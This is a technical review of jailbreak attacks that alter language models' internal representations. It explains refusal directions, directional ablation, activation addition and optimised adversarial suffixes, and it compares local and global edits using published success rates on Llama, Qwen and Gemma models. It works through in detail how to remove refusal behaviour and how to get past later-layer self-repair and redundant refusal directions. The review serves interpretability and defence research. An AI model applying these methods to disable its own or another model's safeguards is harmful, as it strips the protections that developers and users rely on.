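# Local and global attacks on a language model's internal representations

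## What an attack on internal representations is, and what makes it local or global

An attack on a language model's internal representations is an attempt to change the model's behaviour by altering what it computes while producing an answer. The usual target is the signal that leads a chat model to refuse harmful requests. If the attacker weakens that signal enough, the model may answer a request that its developer trained it to decline, which is called a jailbreak.

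A model processes each word of the prompt in many steps, and researchers can measure the refusal signal at many of them. A local attack targets the signal at one step and one word, or at a few, while a global attack targets it at every step and every word. This choice may affect how often the attack works and whether it still works on harmful prompts that the attacker did not have when building it. It also affects where in the model defenders would need a safeguard to hold.

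### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023, is old by now, but much of the research on refusal uses it. It has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024). The largest model in the same family has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, according to *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023).

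Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, and writing x for the vector at one token position as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

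- after attention: x̃ = x + Attention(vectors at this and all earlier positions)
- after the MLP: x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

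A forward pass is one run of the model from the input tokens through all layers to a prediction of the next token. It produces a grid of vectors, one for each layer at each token position. An activation site is one cell of this grid, consisting of a layer, a position and the vector there. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 32 × 50 = 1,600 sites, which contain about 6.5 million numbers in total. The grid grows as the model writes, because each token of the answer is added to the input for the next prediction and adds 32 sites.

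Chat models wrap the user's words in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Most researchers look for refusal at the token positions just after the request, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

### The refusal direction

Developers teach a chat model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a model that declines inappropriate or unsupported requests. Nobody writes a refusal rule into the network, so researchers have to use measurements to find whatever internal signal the training produces.

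The standard method for measuring the refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer and each template position after the request, they averaged the activations over each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them many candidate vectors, each pointing from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. They then tested the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and chose the one that best met three criteria: removing it should stop refusals, adding it should cause them, and the model should otherwise behave much as before. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports that the chosen vector for Llama-2-7B-chat comes from layer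 14 and the last token of the prompt. The refusal direction is therefore a local measurement, taken at one layer and token position, even when the attack that uses it is global.

The "refusal direction" is named for what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues say that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" and that its meaning remains unclear. Other directions are also connected with declining a request. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The safety-related directions were more similar to each other. In work on jailbreaks, "refusal direction" nearly always refers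 to the safety direction.

Once the attacker has scaled the direction to length 1 and called it r, there are three formulas to know. For an activation x:

- projection, the length of x's component along r: x·r
- directional ablation, which removes that component: x' = x − (x·r)r
- addition, which shifts x along r by a chosen amount a: x' = x + a r

Suppose vectors had three numbers instead of 4,096, and the average activation was (4, 5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new harmful prompt produces x = (5, 5, 2), whose projection onto r is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose projection onto r is 0. The third number doesn't change because the third number of r is 0.

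Addition with a = −7 would have given the same result, but only for this prompt. Another activation, (1, 2, 3), has a projection of 2.2. Ablation removes 2.2 and again leaves a projection of 0. Adding −7r gives (−3.2, −3.6, 3), with a projection of −4.8, so the activation points well away from refusal. The amount ablation removes depends on the activation, whereas addition moves every activation by the same amount. Addition with a positive a pushes activations towards refusal, which Arditi and colleagues used to make models refuse harmless requests.

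In the example, harmless prompts have an average projection of 1.4. Ablation sets a harmful prompt's projection to 0, which is below that average. Attacks differ in whether they aim to remove the refusal signal entirely or set it to the level of a harmless prompt.

### Two ways to attack: editing activations and choosing text

The direct way is activation editing, in which the attacker applies one of these formulas while the model runs. This requires the model's weights and the ability to change activations at every step of generation. As Akar (2026) points out in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, anyone who can reach the model only through a chat window therefore can't use this method. Models with public weights don't have this obstacle. Arditi and colleagues showed that an attacker can also build directional ablation permanently into the weights, with mathematically the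 same effect, and then run the altered model as usual.

An attacker can change the activations indirectly by choosing the input text. The most common form is an adversarial suffix, optimised text that the attacker appends to a prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023, originally looked for a suffix that made the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. It starts from a placeholder string, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would help, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

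An attack on internal representations can use the same search with a different goal. Cakar and colleagues look for a suffix that gives a small projection onto the refusal direction. Akar looks for one whose activations match those an edit would have produced. Both searches need access to the model's internals, but the finished suffix is ordinary text, so trying it requires no such access.

An edit gives the attacker more control than a suffix because it sets the activation at a site to exactly the value the attacker wants. A suffix can only push the activation towards that value, using tokens that exist in the vocabulary. Akar found that suffixes made of freely chosen vectors, which no user could type, came closer to the target than suffixes of real tokens did. A suffix also cannot change activations at the positions of the request before it, because attention runs from earlier tokens to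 later ones. An objective that covers every position therefore includes sites that the suffix cannot affect.

### From one site to the whole forward pass

The scope of an attack is the set of activation sites that it edits or includes in its objective. The four scopes shown here illustrate the range from local to global for Llama-2-7B and a 50-token prompt.

| Scope | Sites covered | What it is limited in |
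|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | Layers and positions |
| One position, every layer | 32 | Positions |
| One layer, every position | 50 | Layers |
| Every layer, every position | 1,600 | Nothing |

The first row is a local attack in both dimensions, the middle two are local in one dimension and unrestricted in the other, and the last is a global attack. Cakar and colleagues built suffix objectives for all four. Other attacks fall in between. For example, Akar's objective is limited to four layers and to the template tokens between the request and the answer.

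In editing studies, a "one-layer" edit usually still applies to every token. Arditi and colleagues add the refusal direction at one layer but at all token positions. Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used editing method that Akar describes, also adds its vector at every position during generation, though Activation Addition, an older related method, uses only one position. In a conversation of a thousand tokens, a one-layer edit at every position changes a thousand sites. If the edit succeeds, that is evidence that editing one layer is enough, but it leaves open whether editing one token would have been enough.

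The same care applies to comparisons within a paper. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every position in every layer, after both the attention part and the MLP, but add at only one layer. Joad and colleagues also ablate everywhere and add at one selected layer. In both papers, ablation and addition differ in formula and in scope, so comparing their results cannot show which of the two made the difference.

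Scope has a weaker meaning for suffixes than for edits. An edit at one site changes that site and whatever the model later computes from it. A suffix can be optimized for an objective defined at one site, but its tokens can alter activations in every layer at every position from the suffix onwards. A "local" suffix attack is therefore local only in what the search measures, and its effect on the forward pass may be very broad. Results about edits don't carry over to suffixes, or the reverse, without further argument.

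### How researchers count successes

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts on which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge is nearly always a program, and there are two main types of these programs.

Refusal-phrase matching is the older type and takes less computation. It looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a success. The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, uses a list of 30 phrases and also requires an answer of at least ten characters. Such a test can count an answer as a success when it only rambles, changes the subject or repeats the question, and as a failure when it opens with an apology and then complies.

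*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how far phrase matching can mislead. One of the attacks it tests translates harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. On two models from 2023 and one from 2025, phrase matching gave this attack an ASR of 96.0%. A second judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, was instructed to rate whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is, and it gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English. Cakar and colleagues found that even with no attack, phrase matching counted 39% of harmful prompts as successes on Llama-2-7B-chat, while two classifiers that judge content counted none.

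Those classifiers are the second type. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, comes with a model trained to decide whether an answer exhibits the harmful behaviour requested. Llama Guard is a family of models from Meta that label text as safe or unsafe. These classifiers are far better than phrase lists, but they still make mistakes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four judges with human labels, and the HarmBench classifier did best, with an accuracy of 82% in one setting and 90% in another. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a trained safety classifier flagged 97% of the answers that people had labelled harmful, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. General chat models grading the same answers flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

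False alarms distort the attack success rate (ASR) most when real successes are rare. An ASR of 60% from a good classifier shows that the attack works, but an ASR of 1% or 2% is hard to distinguish from zero. A ranking of attacks whose scores are all this low is therefore not very reliable.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because many studies count a prompt as a success if any one of several answers passes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt reaches about 60% after 90 attempts (1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6), even though the attack has not improved.

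### Unseen prompts, unseen categories and unseen models

A high ASR on the prompts used to build an attack may only show that the attack fits those prompts. A fairer test uses held-out prompts, which played no part in building or tuning the attack. Building an attack on the refusal direction includes finding that direction from a set of prompts, so Arditi and colleagues filtered their training and validation sets to avoid overlap with the evaluation prompts.

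Testing on held-out prompts makes sense for a universal suffix, which is one suffix optimised on many prompts and meant to work on others, and for activation editing, which usually applies one direction to every prompt. The test does not apply to a suffix optimised for a single prompt, because that suffix is not meant to work on any other.

An attack generalises in the weakest sense if it works on unseen prompts of a familiar kind, as when a suffix optimised on some requests about fraud works on other requests about fraud. Success on unseen categories is a stronger result, since the attacker had no example of that type of harm. Akar tests the two separately in one of his experiments. He optimises a suffix on five prompts from each of four categories, then tests it on five new prompts from each of those categories, and then on prompts from four categories not used in the optimisation. Cakar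 and colleagues optimise on one collection of harmful prompts and test on another, so the test prompts are unseen, but the categories may well overlap.

The third sense is success on a model that the attacker did not use, which is independent of the other two senses. Akar, for example, tests his basic universal suffixes on a second model with the original training prompts, so only the model is new. A suffix can be tested this way because every language model takes text as input, but a refusal direction cannot. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate all the coordinates of a residual stream, and adjust the weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a vector from one model to mean anything in another. An attacker who edits activations therefore has to compute a new direction for each model, and only the method for computing it might carry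 over.

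## What the structure of the forward pass predicts

Each layer adds to the residual stream, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. We can use this to predict roughly what a local and a global attack should each achieve, without looking at any experiment on scope.

### A model with five layers

Suppose a model has five layers and a single token position. On a harmful request, the layers add 0, 1, 3, 2 and 1 to the projection onto the refusal direction r, so the projection is 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7 after successive layers. The model refuses if the final projection is above 3.5, so it refuses when there is no attack.

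An attacker now applies directional ablation at one point (a cut), which sets the projection there to 0. A cut after layer 2 removes only 1, because that is all the first two layers have written. The remaining layers still write 3, 2 and 1, so the projection ends at 6 and the model refuses. A cut after layer 3 removes 4 and leaves 3, so the model complies. The global attack, which cuts after every layer, leaves 0, but the model already complies at 3, so the global attack has no practical advantage here over a well-placed local one.

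That changes if later layers compensate for the cut, an effect called self-repair. Suppose layer 4 writes 4 instead of 2 whenever the projection that reaches it is 0. The cut after layer 3 now leaves 4 + 1 = 5, and refusal returns. Cutting everywhere still leaves 0, because the attacker removes the extra 4 as soon as layer 4 writes it.

A late cut can also fail because an earlier layer has already copied the signal into another direction. Suppose layer 4 also copies the projection along r that it receives into a second direction, s, at right angles to r, and the model refuses if either projection ends above 3.5. Without an attack, layer 4 receives 4 and writes 4 along s. A cut along r after layer 5 doesn't change that copy, so the model still refuses.

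| Cut along r | Fixed writes | Layer 4 repairs | Layer 4 repairs and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r = 7, refuses | r = 7, refuses | r = 7, s = 4, refuses |
| After layer 2 | r = 6, refuses | r = 6, refuses | r = 6, s = 3, refuses |
| After layer 3 | r = 3, complies | r = 5, refuses | r = 5, s = 0, refuses |
| After layer 4 | r = 1, complies | r = 1, complies | r = 1, s = 4, refuses |
| After layer 5 | r = 0, complies | r = 0, complies | r = 0, s = 4, refuses |
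| After layers 3 and 4 | r = 1, complies | r = 1, complies | r = 1, s = 0, complies |
| After every layer | r = 0, complies | r = 0, complies | r = 0, s = 0, complies |

In the last column, no single cut works, but two cuts work as well as five. So an experiment in which editing one layer fails and editing every layer succeeds does not show that the attacker must edit every layer.

Real prompts have many token positions, which makes an attack on one site weaker still. If the attacker removes the refusal signal only at the last token, attention in the next layer can copy it from another position where it is intact. Editing every position at one layer prevents this. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) edits all tokens at the output of one middle layer because, it argues, no information can then flow around the edit.

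This is true of the signal along r, but an edit along r doesn't change the rest of each vector, which still encodes the user's request. If the early layers could detect from the request that it was harmful, later layers may be able to detect it again.

### Evidence that later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation of this kind in an older 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output from other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next token with how much that score fell.

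When the researchers knocked out an attention layer, the preferred token's score often fell by much less than the layer's direct contribution to it. A later attention layer contributed more, and some late MLPs, which normally push the score down, pushed it down less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

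Partial compensation can defeat an attack. In the five-layer model, the cut after layer 3 removes 4, and the model refuses again if later layers restore more than 0.5, an eighth of the amount removed. However, McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in the scores of factual answers after disabling a whole layer's attention or MLP. They leave open whether later layers also compensate for changes to features, and the refusal direction measures a feature.

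Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made smaller cuts by disabling single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They define self-repair as the expected drop in the correct token's score minus the actual drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the expected drop. An attacker who always cuts at the same place should therefore expect the cut to work on some prompts and fail on others.

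Perhaps 30% of this repair came from normalisation, a step that the equations in the previous section left out. Before each part of a layer reads a vector, the model rescales it to a roughly standard length. Removing one component usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. In the earlier example, ablation turned (5, 5, 2) into (0.8, −0.6, 2). The length falls from 7.3 to 2.2, and after rescaling to length 1 the third number rises from 0.27 to 0.89. The effect in a real model is smaller, because one direction among 4,096 normally accounts for much less of the length. Rescaling strengthens any copy of the refusal signal in another direction, but it cannot restore a projection of exactly 0.

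More recent work suggests that layers counteract each other even without outside interference. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. To test whether one layer was responding to the other, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer counteracted it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer tended to write in the missing direction instead, most strongly in early layers. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that this last result may have a separate cause.

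The correction also varies by direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, the next layer cancelled changes along some directions almost completely and amplified changes along others by about half. If an attacker shifts the projection by −1, the shift one layer later might be close to 0 or about −1.5. Patrawala and colleagues did not measure whether changes along the refusal direction are cancelled or amplified, so their finding is a reason to expect local edits to be unpredictable, but not to expect them to fail.

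There is reason to doubt that repair protects refusal very well. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions how much of the reported self-repair is real. It shows that setting a component to zero and setting it to its average over a dataset are different doses of ablation, so two studies that both "remove" a component may have changed the model by very different amounts.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) also found that refusal was easier to break than to restore. Removing a single safety feature could end refusal. But when the researchers set one feature back to its value on the original, refused prompt, refusal returned for only 27 of 182 altered prompts that had got past Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. They suggest that a feature's activation depends on interactions across layers, which an edit at one layer does not reach. If so, the involvement of many layers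 is more of a problem for a defender trying to restore refusal at one layer than for an attacker.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

The most thorough way to counter compensation is to remove the signal again after each layer. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for any labelled concept, and its theory also clarifies what directional ablation guarantees.

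A linear classifier provably can do no better than a constant guess, in average loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Directional ablation makes the averages equal at the site where the attacker measured the refusal direction r. In the earlier example, the averages were (4, 5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) for harmless ones. Ablating r turns both into (0.16, −0.12, 1), because they differed only along r.

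The guarantee is limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still rank members of one above members of the other more often than chance. MLPs are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use differences that no linear classifier can. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear model from using such differences would damage the activations, unless one knew in detail how the data arose.

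The guarantee also holds only at the layer and position where r was measured. At another layer, the harmful and harmless averages may differ along another direction, in which case ablating r there closes only part of the gap. The features involved change with depth. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into components. For one component, the most active features at layer 9 concerned content, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concerned the language of refusal, such as apologies and safety warnings. Global ablation as Arditi and colleagues perform it keeps the model from ever representing r, but the model may still represent harmfulness at some layers.

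Belrose and colleagues' procedure, concept scrubbing, deals with this by computing a new eraser for each layer in order. It computes the eraser for layer 1, applies it, runs the edited activations through to layer 2, computes the next eraser there, and so on. Erasers computed on the unedited model and then applied together may miss part of the concept, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones.

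The researchers tested scrubbing on part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Scrubbing raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions at every layer left it at 0.69. The models clearly relied on the information. The implications for refusal are less clear, because part of speech matters for almost every word and the researchers call for tests on much narrower concepts.

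A separate test on BERT, an older model, fits the five-layer example. Erasing part-of-speech information at one layer had only a mild effect until layer 8, and the effect was largest at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues took this to suggest that the model uses the information mainly at layer 11. But later layers may also have recomputed the parts of speech after an early erasure, with too few layers left to do so after a late one.

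Editing every layer can degrade a model's overall performance. Applying an older, less precise eraser to every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the error to 3.24 bits per byte, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to damage to other useful features. A global attack repeats any such damage at every layer, so it could remove refusal completely and still leave the model giving worse answers than it would under a local attack. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would then score the global attack too highly.

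### More than one direction

An attack also has to choose directions, and a "global" attack may cover every layer but very few directions. If layer 4 of the five-layer model writes along s without needing any signal along r, cutting r after every layer would leave s at 4, and the model would refuse.

If two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that site, but can still change it in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports a second direction that also controlled refusal and was at right angles to the usual one. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, presumably because some layer reads one and writes the other.

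They therefore propose a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer considered. They search for directions that nearly meet this condition at the last token position on harmful prompts.

They found several such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, all from 2024. Ablating each one caused more jailbreaks than ablating a random vector, although the directions found later were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together raised the ASR step by step, as judged by a model fine-tuned for the StrongREJECT benchmark. With four or more, the ASR was higher than from ablating the standard refusal direction. Ablating several standard directions taken from different layers brought no improvement. This suggests that the existence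 of separate mechanisms matters more than how the standard direction changes with depth.

The weights show signs of the same redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of finding the neurons most relevant to refusal. In four models, only 3% to 6% of the neurons in either method's top 1% were in both, yet edits based on either set made the models refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses redundancy as a defence. It ablates all known refusal directions at every layer and position during training, so that the model has to develop a new one.

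A global attack already covers every layer, so if a global attack along one direction leaves some refusals, it can't be extended to more layers, but adding more directions might help.

### Zero need not be the harmless value

Even with the right direction, an attack must choose a target value for the projection. Directional ablation sets the projection to 0, which assumes that 0 means "no refusal". Marshall and colleagues argue that this assumption is unjustified. Typical activations often lie far from the zero vector, and a harmless prompt can have a projection well away from 0.

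They propose a different reference point, the average activation on harmless prompts. Writing m for that average, and keeping r at length 1, the corrected edit is:

x' = x − (x·r)r + (m·r)r

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the third restores the projection onto r to its average for harmless prompts. In the earlier example this average, m·r, is 1.4, so the corrected edit turns the harmful activation (5, 5, 2) into (1.64, 0.52, 2), whose projection is also 1.4. A function with a linear part plus a constant is called affine, which explains the paper's title.

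On a recurrent model, unlike the transformers discussed elsewhere in this report, plain ablation produced nonsense while the corrected edit produced coherent text. On Llama 3 8B, however, the researchers got the most consistent control by going past the harmless average by half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. The harmless average is a better-motivated target than 0, but it is not exactly where refusal stops.

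The choice of target value matters more when ablation covers more layers. Ablation at one layer introduces one error, which later layers may correct, but ablation at every layer introduces an error wherever the average projection for harmless prompts is not 0. Setting the projection to 0 can even move an activation further from the harmless average, as it does when that average is −3 and a harmful prompt's projection is −1.

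### What changes when the attacker can only choose text

A suffix attack cannot cut anything. It can only search for tokens that lower a number, called the loss, and scope determines what goes into that number. In the one-site objective of Cakar and colleagues, the loss is the squared projection at layer 14 and the last token. In their global objective it is the average squared projection over all L layers and P positions:

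loss = (1 / (L × P)) × sum over all sites of (x·r)²

They use the layer-14 direction at every layer, so this section's points about changes with depth apply here too. The problem of zero also applies, because the loss is lowest when every projection is exactly 0.

Because the loss is an average over sites, it can also fall sharply without any change at the site that matters most. With 32 layers and 60 positions, there are 1,920 sites, each with a weight of 1/1,920. Suppose one site determines whether the model refuses and has a projection of 5, while the other 1,919 have a projection of 1. The loss is (1,919 × 1 + 25) / 1,920, or about 1.01. If a search then lowers the 1,919 projections to 0.1 and leaves the decisive one at 5, the loss becomes (1,919 × 0.01 + 25) / 1,920, or about 0.023. This is a drop of about 98%, but the model may refuse exactly as before.

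Squaring the projections limits this dilution but doesn't remove it. At the start, slightly lowering the decisive projection reduces the loss five times as much as lowering any other projection by the same amount. By the end, the decisive site accounts for 57% of the remaining loss, so a search that continued long enough could reduce the loss most by lowering the projection there. Dilution is mainly a danger for searches that stop early or run out of token swaps that lower the decisive projection.

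Many of the 1,920 terms cannot change, because a suffix has no effect on the positions before it. If 40 of the 60 positions come before the suffix, 40 × 32 = 1,280 terms have the same value for every suffix, so their gradient with respect to the suffix tokens is zero.

These fixed terms add the same constant to the loss of every candidate suffix, so they don't change how the search ranks them, but they make the loss harder to interpret. If a suffix lowers the 639 ordinary projections it can affect from 1 to 0.1, the average over all sites falls by only about a third. A global loss that seems stuck may therefore already be nearly as low as any suffix can make it.

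The fixed positions also hold any refusal signal the request produced there, and every later token can still attend to it. Text placed before the request would not have this limitation.

There is nonetheless a good case for the wide objective. In the five-layer model, the projections after successive layers are 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7, and their squares add up to 102. If a suffix makes layer 3 write 1 less, the last three projections all fall by 1 and the sum drops by 31. If it makes layer 5 write 1 less, only the last projection falls and the sum drops by 13. The wide objective therefore favours changes early in the forward pass, which leave later layers less to rebuild the signal from.

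The wide objective also registers self-repair. Suppose a suffix brings the projection after layer 3 down to 0 and layer 4 responds by writing 4. An objective limited to layer 3 is now at its minimum, so the search has nothing left to reduce, even though the projection ends at 5. In the wide objective, the last two layers still contribute 16 + 25 = 41, which the search can try to reduce. Whether this advantage outweighs dilution depends on how strongly the model repairs itself and how many sites matter, and we can't deduce either from the architecture.

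### What experiments can test

The five-layer model predicts that an activation edit that cuts the signal at one layer works best in a middle range of layers, after most of the signal has been written and before it has been copied elsewhere. If such a cut works as well as ablation at every layer, repair must be too weak to matter for refusal. If it fails, a cut at a few neighbouring layers is the next thing to try, since two cuts were enough even in the hardest version of the example. An edit at one position should do worse than an edit at every position of the same layer if attention carries the signal between positions. If a one-layer edit beats a global one, the likely reasons are that the global edit damaged other features or that the target value was badly chosen.

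For suffixes, measurements inside the attacked model could distinguish the competing explanations, which the success rate alone cannot do. If dilution is the cause, the global loss should fall a lot while the projection at the decisive site stays high. If self-repair is the cause, a suffix optimized for a local objective should lower the projection at the targeted site, but the projection should rise again in later layers. An objective covering a few well-chosen layers might avoid both problems, because it has fewer irrelevant terms than a global objective and still includes some of the layers where repair would appear.

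The predictions for held-out prompts depend on whether the decisive sites are the same for every prompt. If they are, a narrow objective aimed at those sites should carry over to new prompts about as well as a wide one. If the sites vary, as the uneven repair that Rushing and Nanda found suggests they might, a narrow objective could fit the training prompts but fail on others, so the advantage of a wide objective should be larger on held-out prompts than on training prompts.

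## Experiments that edit activations at one layer, a few layers or all of them

The most direct way to test the effect of scope is to apply the same edit to the same model and change only which layers it covers. Two small, informal experiments come close to this. The larger published studies usually change the kind of edit too, so scope is only one possible reason why a local attack might beat a global one. All the success rates in this section come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models resist these attacks.

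### Ablation at every layer, addition at one

Arditi and colleagues provide the baseline for most later work. They applied global ablation to 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, then gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The models refused less often and gave more unsafe answers. On Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

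To cause refusal, by contrast, they added the direction at one layer only. Gemma 7B then refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

The formulas suggest why the two edits differ in scope. Ablation can be repeated safely because once the projection is 0, ablating again changes nothing unless a layer has since written more of the signal. Repeated additions, however, accumulate. In the earlier example, the harmful and harmless averages have projections of 6.4 and 1.4, so the difference between them has length 5. Adding this difference once raises a typical harmless activation's projection to 6.4, the harmful average. Adding it at each of 32 layers would raise the projection by 160, far outside the model's normal range.

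Adding a signal also requires less repetition across layers than removing one, because the residual stream carries an added signal forward, whereas later layers may write a removed signal again. The success of one-layer addition is therefore weak evidence about whether editing one layer is enough to remove refusal.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the direction at just one layer, again at all positions, and found this about as effective as global ablation. On Llama 3 8B, 1% of answers contained a refusal phrase, and Llama Guard 2 judged 16% safe, compared with 15% under global ablation. If self-repair were strong enough to protect refusal in these models, the one-layer subtraction should have failed.

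However, the local edit worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the global edit did. The researchers measured this with cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. For Llama 3 8B, the loss on the unedited model's answers to harmless instructions was 0.195 without an edit, 0.213 with global ablation and 0.441 with one-layer subtraction. Subtraction led to a higher loss than ablation on this kind of text in all 13 models.

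The formula is a better explanation for this than the scope. In the example, subtracting 5 lowers the harmful average to 1.4, the same as the harmless average, but it also lowers the harmless average to −3.6. Ablation moves both to 0. An attacker who uses subtraction has to apply it to every prompt or find a way to tell which prompts are harmful.

Global ablation did little damage overall, which is still informative because damage could have built up from layer to layer. Benchmark scores dropped by less than 1% on average, excluding TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods on which every model's score fell. Some drops were larger. For example, Qwen 7B went from 48.1% to 41.8% on a set of school mathematics problems.

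Global attacks did not always succeed either. Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights of six models, tested them on 159 HarmBench requests and classified the responses with HarmBench's own classifier. They ran each model with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

| Model | ASR with system prompt | ASR without |
|---|---|---|
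| Llama-2-7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt tells the model to be safe, but the wording alone does not explain the difference, because the edited Qwen 7B still had an ASR of 75.5% with the same prompt. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2-7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

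So on Llama 2, an edit that already covers every site can still fail on most requests, with no layers left to add.

### Changing only the layers

In an online discussion after the paper came out, one of its authors described a simple test of locality on Qwen 1.8B, a 24-layer model from 2023. He ablated the refusal direction from a starting layer through the last layer, and varied the starting layer. Ablating before about layer 14 or after about layer 17 made little difference. He then found that ablating the direction only at layers 14 to 17 was roughly as effective as ablating it at all layers.

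This is close to what the five-layer model predicts, with cuts in a middle range of layers producing most of the effect. Four neighbouring layers, a sixth of the model, were enough. However, the author gave no success rates and tested only one small model. It is also unclear whether fewer than four layers would have worked.

A short course project from July 2026 ran a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from 2024. Its author measured a refusal direction at each layer, using 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts. He then tested three edits, each applied at every token position, on 100 JailbreakBench requests and used phrase matching to judge the responses.

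| Edit | ASR | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, ablated at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, ablated at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

Ablating layer 12 alone had turned more refusals into compliance than ablating any other single layer, so it was the obvious layer to leave out of the ablation. Leaving it out made no visible difference. The author concluded that several layers hold refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary.

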